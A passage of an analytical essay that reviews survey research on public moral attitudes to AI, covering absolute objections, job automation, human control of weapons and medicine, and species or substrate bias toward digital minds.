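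Headlines are weak evidence of what the public believes. An editor may use moral language to report someone else's outrage, and people can moralise for a technology as well as against it, as when they think it is wrong to refuse a vaccine. The comparison shows that AI has become a moral topic in the news, but the researchers had to ask people to find out who objects to it absolutely.

### Three signs of an absolute objection

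In the next three studies, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several applications of AI. The researchers looked for three signs, all taken from research on protected values, that an opponent's objection was absolute: quantity insensitivity; consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still object if the application proved safe and beneficial; and universalism, the belief that the application is wrong for everyone, including people whose society accepts it.

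Someone who opposed AI art in all three ways would object to a single AI-generated birthday card as much as to a gallery of AI-generated paintings. They would think AI art was wrong even in a country where nobody else objected, and even if the pictures were lovely and no artist lost work.

Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application, and most of those opponents showed each of the three signs. In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), a summary of a talk, Inzlicht reports that most opponents said their view would not change "even if the benefits grew and the risks shrank".

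The benefit described in the question is vague, so the answers don't show whether people would refuse a specific and enormous gain, which is the first test of a refusal. The notes to a podcast episode, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, describe some people's opposition as a matter of "non-negotiable sacred moral values", but these answers are not enough evidence for that claim.

People who say that no benefit would change their minds may still change them for other reasons. Suppose someone objects to AI art because companies trained their models on artists' work without paying for it. Better pictures wouldn't address that objection, so this person would truthfully say that greater benefits make no difference. But this person might well accept AI art if a licensing scheme paid the artists. Similarly, many opponents of organ markets changed their minds once Tetlock revised the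 proposal to deal with exploitation.

Opponents may also reject the premise of a survey question. People who distrust AI companies have heard many promises that the technology is safe, and when a survey asks them to imagine that it is, some will answer as if this were another promise.

### How much of the public objects absolutely

The share of the public who object absolutely to an application is the share who oppose it multiplied by the proportion of those opponents whose objection is absolute. In their abstract, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe that proportion as "most", which could be anything from just over half to all of them. The table gives the result for the least and most opposed applications.

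| Share of the public opposed | Just over half of opponents are absolute | Three-quarters are | All are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (least opposed application) | 3% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 44% (most opposed application) | 22% | 33% | 44% |

On this calculation, absolute objectors make up about 3% to 6% of the public for the application people oppose least and 22% to 44% for the one they oppose most, so they are a minority even at the top of the range. Inzlicht also calls them a minority in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, an essay on whether it is reasonable to treat AI as a matter of absolute principle.

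An earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, from when the project had two studies and four applications, reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four: art, companionship and legal AI. "Most" therefore did not hold for every application, and the "just over half" column may overstate the low end for some.

The three signs may also appear in different people. If 60% of opponents show each sign, possibly none show all three. Some opponents must show all three only if the percentages add up to more than 200, and even if 80% show each sign, as few as 40% could show all three. The real overlap is probably much larger than these minimums, because people who are absolute in one way tend to be absolute in others. But a definition that required all three signs would give smaller numbers than those in the table.

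However, each row covers only one application. Someone who objects absolutely to AI companions may accept AI art, so the share who object absolutely to at least one use is at least as high as the share for the most opposed use, and probably higher. In the University of Wisconsin survey, the share who agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits falls within the same range.

### One general attitude, explained in practical terms

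The researchers then asked whether people have a separate objection to each use of AI or one attitude to all of them. They used structural equation models to estimate how many underlying attitudes it takes to reproduce the correlations between people's answers. If worries about legal AI came from fear of wrongful convictions and worries about AI companions came from fear of loneliness, it should take several, but one was enough. People who moralised one application tended to moralise the rest, and the researchers conclude that a general moral sentiment lies behind the objections.

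The single factor is good evidence that the answers go together, but much weaker evidence of why. Practical worries can also apply to AI in general. Someone who thinks AI companies are dishonest, or that data centres use too much electricity, has a reason to object to every application. The earlier abstract concludes that the moral attitude comes first and the reasons later, but surveys that measure both at the same time can't establish that order.

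When the researchers asked people to explain their views, those who moralised AI mostly gave practical reasons. They may feel that AI is wrong and then look for an argument that sounds respectable, which would also explain why rebutting the argument changes so little. But practical and moral reasons are hard to separate in ordinary speech. Someone who says AI "takes work from illustrators" is describing a consequence, but may also think it unjust. Survey respondents may also choose the reasons they expect strangers to accept.

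Some people who publicly complain about AI's errors or energy use may object even if those problems are fixed, so negotiators who fix them could be disappointed. It is also risky to assume that people who object absolutely are defending human control, since few of the reasons people give for disliking AI art have much to do with who is in charge.

### Refusing a useful tool months later

The fourth study is the most valuable because it compared what people had said with what they later did. The researchers went back to participants from two of the surveys, after 75 and 573 days, and gave them a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each additional standard deviation in moralisation score was associated with 42% less use of AI.

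A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If they follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average moralises AI more than about 84% of the others. For every ten times an average participant used AI, this person would use it about six times. If the same proportion held further up the scale, someone two standard deviations above the average would use it three or four times.

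Unlike people answering the surveys, participants in this study gave up a benefit, so it applies a mild version of the fourth test of a refusal, that the person really loses something by refusing. The researchers had also measured the attitude beforehand, in some cases more than a year and a half earlier, so participants could not have invented it afterwards to justify how they had done the task.

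The result is still a correlation. People who moralise AI may also have less practice with it or doubt its accuracy more, and either could keep them from using it to grade. The sacrifice was also small compared with a lost job or a delayed treatment.

A 42% reduction is also not a complete refusal. Someone with an absolute objection to using AI should not use it at all, unless they object only to other applications. Some people could have avoided the tool entirely while others used it as much as anyone, or many people could have used it a little less. We would expect only the first pattern if people were acting on a protected value. The reduction does show that the survey answers were more than talk, since they predicted a choice that required sacrifice long afterwards.

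### Five perceptions that predict what people accept

A second study seems to support the opposite view, that judgements about AI follow from what people think it does. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Each person saw 12 at random, so about 70 people judged each one. For each item, participants ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

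The researchers fitted an equation that predicted each item's average rating from the share of people who ticked each description. To avoid testing the equation on the data that produced it, they fitted it to 99 items, predicted the hundredth, and repeated this for every item. The five perceptions explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so even here people were doing more than weighing risks against benefits. For example, a romantic relationship with a robot had an average rating of 1.89, although only 42% of people thought it risky, while 97% thought it unnatural.

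The 91.4% figure is probably too high. The same people ticked the descriptions and gave the ratings a few minutes apart, and someone who dislikes a use will readily call it risky. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, weighting the two groups equally. The explained share then fell to 46.6%, which is still large for such a strict check.

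Perceptions can explain this much and still leave room for absolutists, because the two studies measure different things. Eriksson and colleagues explain why some uses are more acceptable than others on average, while the moralisation study is about why some people object more than others. Suppose that ten people in a hundred give every use the lowest mark, 1, regardless of its risks and benefits. The other ninety judge purely by risk and benefit, and their average marks for the different uses range from 2 to 6. The averages for the whole hundred then range from 1.9 to 5.5, and risk and benefit explain all of the variation in them, even though one person in ten is an absolutist.

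Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings in the study, so explaining 91.4% of those differences explains only about a third of the total. The rest comes from disagreement between people and from chance, and it is large enough that it could include a minority with fixed views whom the averages don't reveal.

Eriksson and colleagues also did not ask whether a greater benefit would change anyone's mind. Their respondents accepted beneficial uses more readily, but people who have decided a use is wrong may deny that it has benefits. People who rejected a use and people who accepted it largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but barely agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). This looks like the wishful thinking Baron and Spranca predicted.

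These results do not conflict, because most people's acceptance of AI depends on what they think a use involves, while a minority say that for some uses theirs does not. The studies do differ on how long the objections are likely to last. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22), even for uses at work that they may not have chosen. Some objections may therefore soften with familiarity, although people who object to AI will also tend to avoid it.

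### Uses of AI that involve public power

Neither study asked whether people would accept an AI government, but the list of 100 uses does include several tasks of the state. Every one in the table scored below 4, the neutral point. The last column shows what the researchers' equation for organisational uses gives when the five perceptions of each task go into it:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

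Each perception is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1.

| Task given to AI | Average rating | Rating from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 1.83 |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 2.11 |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 2.39 |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 2.54 |
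| Running elections, including counting votes | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 4.06 |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 3.82 |

Nothing in these results suggests that Americans have a special taboo against machines exercising public power. If they did, these tasks should score well below what the five perceptions predict. Only eligibility for benefits does, and it is one of the least powerful tasks on the list. People also rated an AI robot delivering a baby (1.75) as less acceptable than an AI drafting policy. However, the equation was fitted to data that included these tasks, so some agreement is expected, and a person who thinks machines should never rule may express that by ticking "unnatural".

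Only 29% thought that having AI draft policies would benefit anyone. If everyone had thought so and nothing else had changed, the average rating would have risen from 2.62 to about 3.4, according to the equation, which is still on the unacceptable side. If nobody had thought it risky either, the average would have reached 4.5. These estimates are speculative, because the estimated effect of benefit on organisational uses was not statistically significant and the tick box did not record how large a benefit people had in mind. But they are consistent with the polls in which people wanted AI to be safe before they would consider its advantages.

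People were much more comfortable with using power over AI than with deferring to it. They found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing, rating this 5.24. Following an AI's advice when no human can understand its reasoning scored only 3.06.

Research on weapons comes closer to an absolute rule about control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures what it calls principled opposition by asking whether people agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers acknowledge that these statements are not well suited to testing whether opposition depends on results. That would take questions that vary the weapon's performance or the number of civilians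 it harms.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test whether any benefit would change opponents' minds. Registered in May 2026 with a planned sample of about 1,500 Americans, the experiment compares human decision-makers with AI weapons or AI judges and raises the AI's stated advantage in steps from 1% to 100%. The advantage may be better performance, fairer treatment or lower cost. People who reject the AI at every step on all three count as "never-switchers". This is a much harder test than asking about benefits in general.

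The study also tests whether participants will make a real sacrifice, though a small one. The researchers set aside $100 for a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, and participants can double the donation by giving up a 75-cent bonus. Only one randomly chosen participant has their choice carried out, so the expected cost of choosing to give up the bonus is far less than a cent.

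The study is most useful on the question of human control because half the participants consider an AI that acts alone and half consider one whose decisions a person must authorise or can override. If never-switchers are common in the first group and rare in the second, they are refusing to give up human control. If they are equally common in both, they object to the AI itself, and keeping a human in charge would not satisfy them.

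## How much refusal survives when the machine is described as better

People who say that no benefit would change their minds are predicting how they would react to an offer nobody has made. Researchers can test that reaction more directly by asking about the same decision twice, first with today's AI and then with an AI that outperforms people. If someone refuses only the first time, the objection was to the machine's ability. Someone who refuses both times may object on principle, but may also be worried about jobs or doubt that the machine is better.

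### From 30% of occupations to 58%

*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), a survey by two Harvard researchers, used this method to ask 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant rated ten occupations chosen at random, which produced 23,570 ratings. For each occupation, they read the title and description from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and said whether AI, given what it can do now, should assist workers with the job's core tasks or take over those tasks completely. They then imagined an AI that could outperform humans at those tasks for much less money, and answered again.

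A majority supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with today's AI, and in 58.3% when the AI was described as better and cheaper. Support for AI as an assistant rose only from 94% to nearly 96%, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's reprint of a Harvard Business School article. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about performance and will fade as AI improves.

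These percentages count occupations, not people. An occupation has majority support whether 51% or 95% of its raters favour automating it, so a modest change in opinion can give many more occupations majority support. If support across occupations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average rise of 11 points would raise the share with majority support from 30% to 58%. Large minorities could still reject automation in occupations that count as open to it. Each occupation also had only about 25 raters, so one or two people changing their minds could decide whether it had majority support.

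The second question made the AI both better and cheaper, so the results don't show which change persuaded people. The survey also did not ask participants about automating their own jobs. Riley told Harvard Business School that people may be less comfortable once automation begins and they have more to lose.

### The occupations that stay closed

To find principled objections, Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants responded to seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score lay above 4, the neutral point. About 12% of the occupations, or roughly 110, met this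 standard.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the scores of ten occupations, five from each end of the scale.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
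| Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* says that the closed occupations tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. In many of them, the human being is part of what people want. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but nobody thinks it does a sprinter's job better, because the point of a race is to see what people can do. Many believers would say something similar about a priest. People may therefore refuse machines in these jobs for reasons that have little to do with human control.

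The administrative law judges matter more for the question of who governs, because they exercise public power when they decide disputes between individuals and government agencies, for instance over disability benefits. Their score is almost the same as the therapists'. People may object to a machine holding that power, or they may want someone who can sympathise to hear their case. Public work itself does not seem to be the problem, because transportation planners also help to shape public policy and are among the occupations people least mind automating. The ten published scores do not include legislators, other judges or military commanders. The result for administrative law judges makes it plausible that people would also want to keep machines out of the higher courts, but it is weak evidence of what they think about a machine that makes laws or commands an army.

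The 12% figure is less exact than it looks. The institute describes a "complete rejection" that holds even when AI is better and cheaper, but with an average score of 5.9, some raters may not have objected. The cut-off can also undercount opposition. With 25 raters and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the confidence interval extends about 0.6 either side of the average, so an occupation scoring 4.5 would count as ambivalent even though its raters leaned towards calling automation wrong. The score also relies on people's own statements that AI's ability is irrelevant, much like the answers of the opponents who said no benefit would change their minds.

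A larger group of occupations is harder to explain. Even with the better AI, about 42% of the 940 occupations lacked majority support, so at least 30% lacked it without being morally repugnant to automate. SUFE gives nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers as examples of jobs for which technical advances alone were not enough to win majority support. People may fear a rare disaster at a reactor however well the AI performs on average, and they may want bakers to keep their jobs. The occupations that met resistance also tended to pay better, so some participants may have been protecting good jobs.

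Asking about whole occupations can also hide what people object to. In their own research, Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications professionals accepted AI for some tasks but not others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because it "wouldn't be my contribution". A person who wants human judges might likewise accept AI summarising the evidence and object only to it giving the verdict.

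### A more accurate reader of medical scans

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and to say whether they would rather rely on information from the AI alone, a human alone, or a combination. Most (81%) chose the combination, while 14% chose the human alone and 3% the AI alone. Support for the AI alone was no higher than 5% in any party, age group or income group. The human alone was most popular in households earning under $50,000 a year (20%) and least popular in those earning over $200,000 (8%).

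Choosing both lets the machine's reading influence the diagnosis and keeps a person who can notice a mistake and object, so it is neither a refusal nor a surrender. But the question did not say whose reading would prevail if the two disagreed, which determines who has control. Some of the 81% may want a doctor who can overrule the AI, while others may want the AI to catch the doctor's mistakes.

Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill thinks the wish for a human second opinion reflects a lack of trust in AI. Asking for one could also be a sensible way to get the best diagnosis, because an AI that is more accurate than a doctor may still be less accurate than the two together. Suppose the AI misses 5 cancers in 100, the doctor misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the hospital follows up whenever either of them sees a problem, it misses only 1 in 200, though it also gets more false alarms. Someone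 who cared only about finding cancers would choose the combination.

Only the 14% clearly gave up accuracy to have a human doctor. To find out how many of the others would do the same, a pollster would have to tell them that involving the doctor made the diagnosis less accurate.

People were much less willing to take orders from a machine. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15% were willing. The question did not describe the AI as better than a human boss, so some of the 80% may expect an AI to be a bad boss.

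### Machines that decide on life and death

A ban on machines that kill without human control is one of the most likely candidates for an absolute rule, and popes have taught it too. *Beyond Killer Robots*, the survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, measured support for this rule with three statements of principle. Respondents then rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

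In Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy, agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control averaged between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7. The researchers don't report what share of people agreed, but averages this high mean that at least 70% of those who answered must have, and the true share is probably higher. If exactly 70% agreed, all of them as strongly as possible, and everyone else was neutral, the average would be only 6.1.

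The table compares this principle with support for three of the uses, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI analyses satellite images to find supply routes | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
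| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average fell below the neutral point of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Many people probably agreed that machines should never kill without human control but still found such a machine at least tolerable. The question described a defensive system, so they may have thought of it as protection against attackers. The students Baron and Leshner interviewed similarly named an exception to a rule and went on saying "never".

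The principle was also only weakly linked to opinions about other military uses. After allowing for people's general views on AI and on the use of force, holding the principle had almost no link with supporting the six uses overall (a standardised coefficient of −0.02). The link was clearer for the autonomous lethal system alone (−0.17), but still much weaker than the link between support and believing that AI benefits society (0.74). In these four countries, people's answers about the principle varied almost as much as their answers about AI's benefits, so near-universal agreement can't explain the weak links.

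The study did not vary the weapons' performance, but it shows that a person's answer to a "never" question poorly predicts their answer about a particular machine. Wording may also matter. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans opposed the military using AI to "select" targets by 51% to 36%. The Europeans in the table leaned towards accepting an AI that identifies "possible" targets, which leaves room for a person to choose.

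### What "autonomy" means in a study of trade-offs

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, made people choose between values instead of rating each one. They recruited 1,789 US adults and kept 1,649, after excluding those who failed attention checks, finished unusually quickly or slowly, or gave no consistent answers. Participants read ten scenarios in which an AI assistant had to favour one of two values, drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They answered each scenario twice, with the options reversed the second time, and the researchers counted only choices that stayed the same.

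Of the participants, 32.6% chose safety most often, 22.6% honesty, 19.2% autonomy, 18.1% helpfulness and 7.6% equity. "Autonomy" in this study means that the assistant does what its user asks without trying to protect or steer them, so the 19.2% is not the share of Americans who put human control first. The table shows all four scenarios that involved autonomy.

| The user's request | Autonomy option | Alternative | Chose autonomy |
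|---|---|---|---|
| Increase a drone's range and payload for disaster relief | Help with the full design | Suggest a less powerful design (safety) | 55% |
| Plan an alternative treatment after stopping chemotherapy | Help without challenging the decision | First explain how stopping affects survival (honesty) | 38% |
| Write a resignation letter after a bad day at work | Write it | First go through savings and other options (helpfulness) | 36% |
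| Write a satirical sketch that uses male stereotypes | Write it as planned | Suggest replacing the stereotypes (equity) | 74% |

The machine has no authority over anyone in these scenarios. The user can ignore the assistant's advice, and in the resignation scenario, the 64% who preferred the alternative wanted the assistant to give advice and then write whatever letter the user decided on. The scenarios also didn't say that the AI was a better judge than the user, so they don't test whether people would defer to a superior machine.

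The results suggest that few people treat even this mild kind of autonomy as absolute. Someone who always put it first would have chosen it in all four scenarios, but at most about 36% can have done so, because that is the share who chose it for the resignation letter. People also chose autonomy less often when the stakes were higher, 46% of the time for the drone and the cancer treatment compared with 54% for the letter and the sketch.

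Their other choices were flexible too. Among the 504 people who gave stable answers to all ten scenarios, only 22.6% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values, compared with 11.7% expected from random choices. Some of the rest could still have put autonomy first every time and been inconsistent only about the other four. But most people seem to have judged each case separately, which is consistent with weighing values rather than applying one rule. The options were also mild enough that someone with an absolute objection to machine rule could have chosen any of them without contradicting it.

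### People may not believe the machine is better

People may not believe a survey that tells them a machine is better. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, by Purcell and Bonnefon, reports four experiments on AI systems that judge people's moral character. People's acceptance of these systems depended on how good they expected the scores to be, and their view of themselves as special distorted those expectations. A person who thinks no machine could understand their case won't be reassured to hear that it does better on average. This is a particular problem for survey questions about judges and therapists, whose work depends on understanding individuals.

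Doubt of this kind can look like a principled refusal. Suppose a human judge gets 90% of cases right, and a survey describes an AI that gets 95% right. One participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the description is true. If it is false, they expect the AI to get only 80% right. On average they expect it to get 89% right (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80), so they choose the human judge. They care only about accuracy, but in the survey results they appear to refuse the AI even when it performs better. Raising the AI's stated advantage step by step, as Chan and Kurtis plan to do, won't solve this if people find the larger claims even harder to believe. Researchers would need to ask participants how well they expected the machine to perform, and count as principled only the refusals of those who expected it to do better than a person.

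## Putting humans first: research on animals, machine minds and possible successors

Most people think that human lives matter more than the lives of other beings, a view psychologists call moral anthropocentrism. This view concerns whose welfare comes first, which is a separate question from who makes the decisions, so holding it doesn't necessarily mean rejecting rule by machines. Parents, for example, often put a small child's needs before their own without letting the child run the household.

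Psychologists have measured people's loyalty to their own species in some detail, mostly by asking them whom they would save. The answers show how firm that loyalty is and whether it extends to machines and the distant future. But none of these dilemmas is about who should rule, so drawing conclusions about human control from them requires a further inference.

### Humans and equally intelligent animals

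People may favour humans because humans have richer mental lives than animals, or simply because they are human. The second attitude is speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. The difference matters for AI because a machine might one day match every human mental ability but could never belong to the human species, so a thorough speciesist would still not treat it as an equal.

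In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues ran six studies to separate the two explanations. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed checks on their attention and understanding.

Participants in the first study read about a human and a chimpanzee who had the same deadly disease, when there was only enough medicine for one. The humans had cognitive impairments. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could feel pain equally. The researchers excluded anyone who later rated the chimpanzees' minds clearly lower than the humans'. The second study added chimpanzees whose intelligence equalled or exceeded a typical human's.

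| Who needs the medicine | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: equal, both with lower capacity | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Study 1: equal, both with higher capacity | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Study 1: the chimpanzee is more capable | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Study 2: equal, at any level | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Study 2: the chimpanzee is more capable | 53% | 18% | 29% |

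When the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable, at least 70% of participants saved the human and hardly anyone saved the chimpanzee. Differences in mental capacity therefore can't be the main reason people put humans first.

Capacity still affected whom people saved. In the second study, 85% saved the human when the human was more capable, but only 53% did when the chimpanzee was, which is too close to half to be a reliable majority. If people treated human priority as a sacred value, relative capability should not have changed their answer. Some people may treat it that way, but nearly half the participants did not put the human first when the chimpanzee was more capable.

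Some philosophers argue that a being's moral status depends on the mental capacity typical of its species, which would explain why people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status. Caviola and colleagues tested whether the public reasons this way by inventing extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans are typically as intelligent as humans, and others that they are typically much simpler. The description made no reliable difference. 55% put humans ahead of the typically intelligent Atlans, and 60% put them ahead of the typically simple ones. Far more (85%) put humans ahead of monkeys. When an intelligent Atlan and a human with basic mental capacities both needed help, the average participant was neutral about which to help.

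The same result suggests that a reputation for brilliance as a class would not help AI much. People considered the individual's abilities and whether it was human, and ignored what was normal for its kind.

Participants were also more willing to help a human first than to harm another being for a human's sake. In the last study, 63% would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35% would harm an Atlan to help a human. The figures for monkeys were 82% and 57%. Someone can choose to rescue a human first without believing that humans may treat other intelligent beings however they like, let alone that humans must govern them.

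### What people might expect of a powerful AI

Speciesism comes in two forms, which have different implications for AI. Species-relativists think every individual should favour its own species, much as parents favour their own children. Species-absolutists think humans matter more regardless of who is choosing, so even a non-human should save a human over a non-human. Caviola and colleagues compare the relativist to an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person may say "France first". The absolutist is more like someone who thinks America is superior to every other country.

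To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the species of the rescuer. In one study's scenario, an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability, and only one individual could bring them food. When the rescuer was a human, 79% of participants said it should feed the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees, and the other 40% said it should feed the humans.

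Another study used Atlans and a second extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans, and described all three species as equally intelligent. This time participants could also say that the rescuer should flip a coin.

| Who is choosing, and between whom | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human, between a human and an Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| An Atlan, between an Atlan and a human | 40% | 46% | 14% |
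| An Atlan, between a human and a Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Many people are relativists, since 40% said that an Atlan should save its own kind rather than the human. Participants also showed some absolutism, as they were more willing to let a human favour humans than to let an Atlan favour Atlans. But only 14% thought that an intelligent extraterrestrial should save a human over one of its own. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the absolutist tendency may be largely unconscious, and that most people might reject it if someone pointed it out.

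If people think about AI in the same way, relativists would consider it proper for an AI to favour other AIs, which would give them a strong practical reason to keep it out of power. Absolutists would say that an AI ought to put humans first. They would have less reason to object to an AI ruler that did, so the view that ranks humans highest may be the easier one to reconcile with machine rule.

People who would flip a coin between two individuals might want a powerful AI to be impartial. But in a world with many more digital minds than people, an impartial ruler would give most of its attention to the digital minds. People who are happy with the coin toss might be much less happy with that result.

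The comparison with extraterrestrials has limits. People build and own AI, so they may expect it to serve them regardless of what they think an Atlan should do. It is also unclear whether an AI's own kind would be copies of the same system or all machines. Participants said what a rescuer ought to do, but people deciding whether to trust an AI with power will also care what it is likely to do.

### Children favour humans less

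If favouring humans were a fixed part of human nature, we might expect young children to show it at full strength. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested children aged 6 to 10 and adults in the United States (58 children and 64 adults) and Spain (94 children and 91 adults). Participants heard a story in which a magical snowfall had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others less clever. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Two boats were sinking, and the participant could save only one.

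The researchers scored a choice to save the person as −1, a choice to save the monkey as 1, and "cannot decide" as 0. The table shows the average scores, so a negative number means the group leaned towards saving the person.

| Who is in the boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very smart person and an equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
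| A less smart person and an equally limited monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| A very smart person and a monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults in both countries clearly favoured saving a person over an equally intelligent monkey, while children did so weakly or not at all. When the monkey was smarter than any human, children leaned towards saving it and adults were almost evenly divided.

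The Spanish participants also chose between one individual and five. The children and adults did not differ significantly on the choices between humans and monkeys, and the adults' preference for humans nearly disappeared. With one very smart person in one boat and five equally smart monkeys in the other, the adults' average was 0.16, slightly favoring the monkeys. But *Becoming Speciesist* describes earlier research in which most adults chose one human over 100 dogs, so the number of animals people weigh equally with one human seems to depend heavily on the animal and on how researchers describe it.

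These results suggest that people acquire much of their preference for humans as they grow up, perhaps from their culture. If so, a society with different habits might produce adults with a weaker preference. But learned attitudes can still be very hard to change in adulthood. The study also compared children and adults at a single point in time, so it can't rule out a generational difference, with today's children keeping their views as they age. And children who are fond of monkeys may not feel the same about machines.

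### Minds that run on machines

The closest equivalent of speciesism for AI is substratism, giving a mind less moral weight because it runs on a machine rather than a biological brain. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*, developed an eight-item scale to measure it in five studies with 2,129 people. Scores varied widely. They were related to how threatening people found AI, but only weakly or not at all to other prejudices, so substratism does not seem to be just general hostility to outsiders.

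People's scores on the scale also predicted how far they put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and in decisions about donating to charity. The scores predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition, too.

In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the research. By her account, participants imagined that a computer could perfectly reproduce a human or a pig, including its memories and its ability to enjoy life and to suffer. When they had to choose, they would rather protect a single living person than roughly a thousand digital ones, and they made the same choice between a living pig and a thousand digital copies. She adds that people with stronger substratism gave less money to a charity for the welfare of sentient AI.

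A ratio of a thousand to one is enormous but finite, so it is still a rate of exchange. However, a group whose average or typical answer is near 1,000 could include many people who would never save the copies, however many there were, and many who would save them at much lower numbers.

Loyalty to humanity alone can't explain why people preferred a biological pig to a digital one, since neither is human. They seem to value living bodies over machines in general. That may make them less willing to sacrifice anything for an AI, but it isn't a belief that humans should be in charge, since people can favour the biological pig without thinking that pigs should govern.

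### Doubts that machines can feel

People may also discount digital minds because they don't believe such minds could feel anything. Someone who thinks a digital copy of a person would be a simulation that feels nothing would see nothing wrong with saving one real person instead of a thousand copies. They may have no bias against machines as such, and would give a digital mind full weight if they became convinced it could suffer.

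Suppose a person would value a copy as much as a human if it could feel, but is unsure whether it can. If they think there is a 10% chance that the copies can feel, they should value 1,000 copies as much as 100 humans, on average. They should save the single human only if they put that chance below one in a thousand. Doubt can therefore explain a preference for one human over 1,000 copies only among people who are almost certain that machines feel nothing, unless they are also reluctant to sacrifice a human they know can feel for copies that might not.

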